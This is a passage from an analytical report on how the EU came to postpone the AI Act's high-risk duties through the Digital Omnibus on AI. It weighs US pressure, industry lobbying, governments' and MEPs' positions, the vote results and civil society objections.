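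Proof would require internal Commission documents, such as drafts from before and after a meeting, with minutes or emails that connect the meeting to the change. An official's on-the-record account would also help, as would an unusual phrase or a mistake that appeared first in a lobby paper and then in the proposal. The most useful documents would date from 7 to 19 November 2025, when the postponement probably entered the text.

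### Pressure from Washington

The US government objected to EU digital rules openly and often in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive" regulation, according to AFP's report on the open letter. In August, according to Kroet, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to undermine the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules harmed American companies. American business also lobbied for the delay. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce on 6 June, "strongly" supported a Polish plan to stop the clock. The Chamber is a private business association, so its statement is not evidence of what the US government asked for.

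These threats coincided with trade talks in which the EU was trying to limit American tariffs. In a joint statement on 21 August 2025, the two sides committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but they did not mention the AI Act. The talks gave the Commission a motive to avoid a quarrel over digital rules, but they are not evidence that it offered to delay the high-risk duties in return for anything. Much of the public American criticism also concerned online platforms, which the Digital Omnibus on AI did not deregulate.

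The most direct evidence of US influence is an unnamed senior EU official's remark about "engaging" with Washington, in the *Financial Times* report of November 2025. "Engaging" could mean anything from listening to complaints to negotiating the text. The January study says that the Trump administration backed the campaign for a delay, but it quotes no US government request about the high-risk timetable. The claim that American officials influenced this change therefore depends heavily on that one anonymous, ambiguous remark.

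The Commission's denials also leave open whether officials discussed the omnibus with Washington. In late October, Kroet reported, the Commission still maintained that it was not considering a pause. Three weeks later, it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. When MEPs complained over the summer that Virkkunen had not answered Trump's threats, a spokesperson said that "she will fight back against all unfounded claims".

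The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, which is evidence against a large American role. Easing those duties would have been the obvious way to satisfy a government defending OpenAI, Google and Meta. American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to simplify digital law in general, but the late standards explain much better why the Omnibus delays the high-risk duties in particular.

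### The separate law that industry wanted

After the proposal was published, industry complained mainly about procedure. The Commission had put the delay in the same bill as its other amendments to the AI Act, so the August deadline applied to all of them. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI omnibus* (2026), published on 16 February, that this forced Parliament and the Council to "choose urgency over quality". They had a little over eight months to pass the omnibus, compared with an average of about 20 months for EU laws in the previous parliamentary term and 39 for the AI Act itself.

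DIGITALEUROPE wanted Parliament and the Council to request a separate law containing only the postponement and pass it quickly, so that they would have more time for deeper changes. CCIA Europe had suggested the same in January, but only if negotiations stalled. The European Round Table for Industry's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* also called for swift adoption of the delay and cited the EU's sustainability omnibus as a precedent.

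Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had warned that a delay would give companies time to weaken the Act further. DIGITALEUROPE's plan partly supports their warning, because it openly called for securing the postponement first and reopening the substance afterwards. Parliament and the Council kept both in one law. DIGITALEUROPE still got part of what it wanted on substance. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, but DIGITALEUROPE had asked for the same treatment for all Annex I products, including radio equipment.

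## What governments, MEPs and civil society asked for and how the votes went

### National governments before the proposal

National governments formally raised a delay on 6 June 2025, when their digital ministers met in Luxembourg. Dariusz Standerski, secretary of state for digital affairs in Poland, which then chaired the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. The Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, wanted the planned omnibus to include a further two-year delay for some rules not yet in force, heise reports. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was less definite, saying he was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines" because the standards were late, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025).

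Denmark's minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, went further and demanded a halt to all new digital rules and a reform of data protection law. Bertuzzi reported that Spain warned that simplification must not become deregulation. Virkkunen replied that she did not rule out a postponement. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* later listed Sweden as supporting a delay and Spain and the Netherlands as opposing it, but cited no statement from any of them.

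Germany's position became firmer over the following months. On 29 August the French and German governments announced a joint proposal to the Commission for simpler rules on AI, cybersecurity and data, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. In October Germany sent Brussels its own ten-page paper, which heise's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes. Germany asked for a one-year delay for both Annex I and Annex III systems. It also wanted to abolish the fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk systems and change the test for "systemic risk" in general-purpose models.

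The EU's heads of state and government were much vaguer. In their conclusions of 23 October, which Niestadt quotes, they called for "further ambitious simplification packages" and named digital law as one of several subjects.

France backed the one-year delay at a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, the day before the Commission's proposal. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that both governments supported it, according to *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025). Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron also welcomed a one-year postponement, according to heise's *Sovereignty Summit*. Le Hénanff argued that uncertainty about the Act was slowing European companies while the United States and China led in AI. Wildberger defended a "learn-by-mistakes" approach, in which companies build products first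 and then check carefully that they are safe.

These statements came too late to explain the proposal. On the same day, Armangau and Genovese (2025) reported in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* that the Commission's draft already postponed the duties for CV screening, exam marking and loan applications to December 2027. For Annex III systems, the delay France and Germany endorsed was four months shorter than the one in the draft.

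Governments asked for a delay before the Commission committed to one, although trade associations published the same request that week. The details of the delay look much more like the Commission's own work. Germany and France wanted 12 months and Czechia wanted 24, but none of them is known to have asked for 16 months or for a start date that depended on a Commission decision. Officials discussed the draft informally with national governments in November, so a government may have suggested either idea in private.

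### How the Council came to fixed dates

Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, began work on the delay within weeks. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), a Danish discussion note of 10 December, asked governments whether they agreed that the timetable needed extending, and by how much. It also asked whether they accepted the trigger, wanted member states to have a stronger role in it, or preferred "a timeline not dependent on the availability of support measures". The Danes said they were moving quickly because of "wishes from the Commission, Member States and European companies".

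The note shows that governments were considering a timetable without the trigger before CCIA Europe published its request for fixed dates in January 2026. The Council therefore did not get the idea from that paper, though companies may have suggested it privately.

Bulgaria supported the delay and wanted member states to have more say over the trigger, according to its answers in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). It argued that Annex III systems should have the earlier deadline because they depend less on standards and outside assessment. That reasoning also supports a shorter postponement for these systems, but Bulgaria accepted the longer one the Commission had proposed.

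Cyprus took over the chair in January 2026 and circulated a first compromise text at the end of the month. Governments responded with 226 pages of comments and amendments, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. The second Cypriot text, of 18 February, contained the two fixed dates. Twenty-one governments commented on it in writing, and their answers are in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). On the high-risk timetable they took these positions:

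- Denmark, Sweden, Estonia, Ireland and Hungary supported fixed dates, mostly for the sake of legal certainty. Denmark also wanted the Commission's overdue guidelines on high-risk classification at least six months before the duties began.
- Germany preferred fixed dates too, but with 12 months for both kinds of system. The Annex III duties would then have started on 2 August 2027.
- Austria wanted the duties to apply on time and only the penalties to start later. Authorities could then have advised companies, or ordered them to correct faults, without fining them.

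Austria was the only government to oppose postponing the duties in its comments on that article. Spain and the Netherlands, the supposed opponents, raised no objection to the dates there. Spain did try to limit the delay's lasting effect by proposing that all high-risk systems already on the market comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design never changed. The adopted law sets that deadline only for systems intended for public authorities.

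Germany also suggested giving governments themselves more time, either by extending the deadline for setting up national supervision or through a "standstill period" before the Commission took late states to court. Ireland wanted the idea considered. Delays in setting up national authorities were one of the official reasons for the postponement, so the governments that had missed their deadline had their own interest in a later timetable.

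Far more governments resisted the six-month extension for marking AI-generated content. Poland, which had promoted a "stop-the-clock" delay in June, called the original date of 2 August 2026 a "key red line" because unmarked fakes could mislead voters. Belgium, Greece, Spain and Austria also opposed the extension. As a compromise, Poland proposed a three-month extension, with penalties after six months.

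The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026. It kept most of the Commission's proposal but replaced the trigger with fixed dates, Niestadt reports. Governments also restored a simplified registration duty and added Spain's proposed ban on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. They kept the six months for marking despite the objections.

Some organisations outside the Council also criticised fixed dates. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, wanted the duties to apply only once standards and official guidance were available. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, also supported linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards.

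### Parliament from November 2025 to March 2026

Parliament at first looked like a serious obstacle to the proposal. Before it came out, MEPs told Armangau and Genovese anonymously that they feared it would open a "pandora's box" and mainly benefit large American companies. They accused those companies of stalling on compliance while spending more than ever on lobbying. Members of several groups, including The Left and the liberal Renew Europe, had signalled that they would vote against the proposal.

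Parliament gave the file jointly to its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties. The rapporteurs, or lead negotiators, were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew. The committees adopted their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament approved the negotiating mandate on 26 March with 569 votes in favour, according to iubenda, a compliance software company (*Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, 2026).

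This was a large change from November, probably in part because the anonymous MEPs had been reacting to the whole digital package, including changes to data protection law that the Commission proposed separately. The committees had also restored registration and added their own ban on non-consensual sexual images. By March, refusing any delay would have meant letting the duties start within five months, with most of the standards still missing.

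The committees used the same fixed dates as the Council, which had adopted its mandate five days earlier and was the first to adopt a position that dropped the trigger. Germany had favoured fixed dates in its comments, and the Cypriot text contained them in February. Parliament agreed with the change but was not the first to propose it in a formal text.

### What the negotiators disputed

The high-risk dates were thus settled before the trilogue began. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted in its briefing *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that both sides had proposed the same ones. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm, A&O Shearman, expected the dates to survive but still advised companies to plan for 2 August 2026, because the delay would have no legal effect until both institutions had adopted it.

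The two sides disagreed more on other points, as the table shows.

| Issue | Council's mandate | Parliament's committees | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same dates | Same dates |
| Marking by existing generative AI systems | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws | Commission guidance on complying with both sets of rules | Lighter duties under the AI Act | Machinery moved to its own regulation; possible limits on duties for other products |
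| Registration of systems judged not high-risk | Kept, simplified | Kept, simplified | Kept, with a shorter form |

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Parliament got most of what it wanted on marking: the agreed deadline was one month later than it had proposed and two months earlier than the Council had. Parliament also kept a duty on companies to support their staff's AI literacy. The Council's February draft had followed the Commission in leaving that task to public authorities.

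The change on machinery also moved towards Parliament's position, but it loosened the Act. Reuters links it to calls from companies such as Siemens and ASML. On 12 March, several business organisations had written to both institutions asking that product laws, rather than the AI Act, set the AI requirements for products those laws already covered. The Council did not grant this in the mandate it adopted the next day, but Parliament's committees moved towards it a week later. Lobbying is therefore a more plausible explanation for the machinery change than for the high-risk dates, on which Parliament and the Council never differed.

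### The final vote

The two committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reported. The full Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the result by political group:

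| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR, right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
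| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

More than three quarters of the 174 abstentions came from the three groups to the right of the EPP, and the abstentions were not mainly a protest against the delay. Piotr Müller, a Polish ECR member, said during the debate that his group would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reports similar complaints from both far-right groups and from Renew. Support fell from 569 votes in March to 423 in June, and the group figures suggest that much of the lost support came from MEPs who wanted to go further. Iubenda took the fall as a sign that simplification was divisive.

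The Patriots also tried to have the agreement rejected, but lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Less than seven weeks remained before 2 August, so rejection would probably have let the Annex III duties start on that date as originally planned, contrary to the group's demand for more simplification.

The Greens and The Left said there had been no need to reopen the AI Act and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". As reported, they did not say who was behind the blackmail, so the remark adds little to the evidence of pressure from Washington or from companies. Both groups welcomed the ban on nudification apps, and 35 of the 46 Greens who took part voted for the law. Because the vote covered the whole package, it is a poor measure of what MEPs thought of the delay.

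The French government had publicly supported a postponement, but only 7 of the 73 French MEPs who voted were in favour, and 57 abstained. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) attributes this to the French Patriots' refusal to support the compromise and to widespread abstention among French liberals and Socialists.

### Objections to the delay itself

In an open letter shortly before the proposal, a coalition of civil society organisations and trade unions called for an immediate end to "any attempts to reopen" the AI Act and the EU's data protection laws. Three large NGOs wrote to Virkkunen that the planned changes went "far beyond mere simplification". BEUC, the European consumer organisation, later listed the delay among its objections to the proposal.

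After the trilogue, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, made the fullest case against the result in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), which urged Parliament and the Council to reject it. EDRi argued that employers, schools, police forces and migration authorities already use AI, so each month of delay leaves people without safeguards such as human oversight and risk management. It said the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening the law. It also warned that the deal could set a precedent, with companies learning to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

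The harm to individuals could last longer than the delay because systems already on the market are exempt. DIGITALEUROPE's plan to postpone first and amend later gives some support to the warning about precedent.

Eva Simon of the civil liberties network Liberties argued in *The Digital Omnibus* that the Commission's movable deadline would increase uncertainty for companies. The fixed dates removed that uncertainty but, against Simon's wishes, ruled out a shorter delay.

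Industry replied that the original date was unworkable. DIGITALEUROPE wrote in February 2026 that without standards, guidance and authorities, "compliance is not realistically possible". This is too strong, since the standards are voluntary. But by November 2025 it was too late for EDRi's alternative, which was to have the standards ready on time. Daniel Schnurr of CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, also considered the longer timetable reasonable.

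Austria proposed applying the duties on time but postponing the fines. People affected by AI systems would have had legal safeguards from August 2026, and companies would have had time to correct mistakes without being fined. However, companies would still have borne the higher cost of complying without standards, which the Commission wanted to avoid.

### Objections to the other changes

Critics were more successful in defending the registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. Without it, a company could have exempted its own hiring tool with almost no public record. Civil society groups wrote a separate letter about the issue in February 2026, published by the digital rights organisation Access Now. BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors also wanted registration restored, and the European Economic and Social Committee wanted a duty to register or notify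 decisions that a system is not high-risk, where necessary.

The EU's data protection authorities took a similar view. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. According to Niestadt, they supported the proposal's general aim of making the Act easier to implement but opposed ending registration and changing the AI literacy duty. They also asked for strict limits on using sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect bias in AI systems.

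Governments and MEPs accepted part of this criticism. They kept registration and a weaker literacy duty, and the Council restored the rule that sensitive data may be used for bias correction only where strictly necessary. EDRi acknowledged that one of the worst proposals had been stopped, but criticised the shorter registration form and the removal of machinery. Sweden had supported ending registration, but Italy and Germany had doubts even about shortening the form, so the critics had some allies among governments on registration. They had few on the delay, and they won no concessions on the high-risk dates.

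### Verdicts after the deal

The May agreement satisfied neither BEUC, which regretted the weaker Act, nor CCIA Europe, which said that governments and MEPs should have gone further, according to Reuters. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, July 2026) summarised Politico interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the EU's whole simplification drive too slow and complicated. Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, said the drive was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. These complaints covered about a dozen omnibus bills, so they are weak evidence about the AI Act's timetable in particular.

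Raposo and EDRi criticised the postponement for opposite reasons. Writing in September 2026, Raposo objected that it left in place demands she considered excessive, whereas EDRi valued those demands. Lightening the duties before December 2027 would answer her criticism, while applying the existing duties from that date would answer EDRi's.
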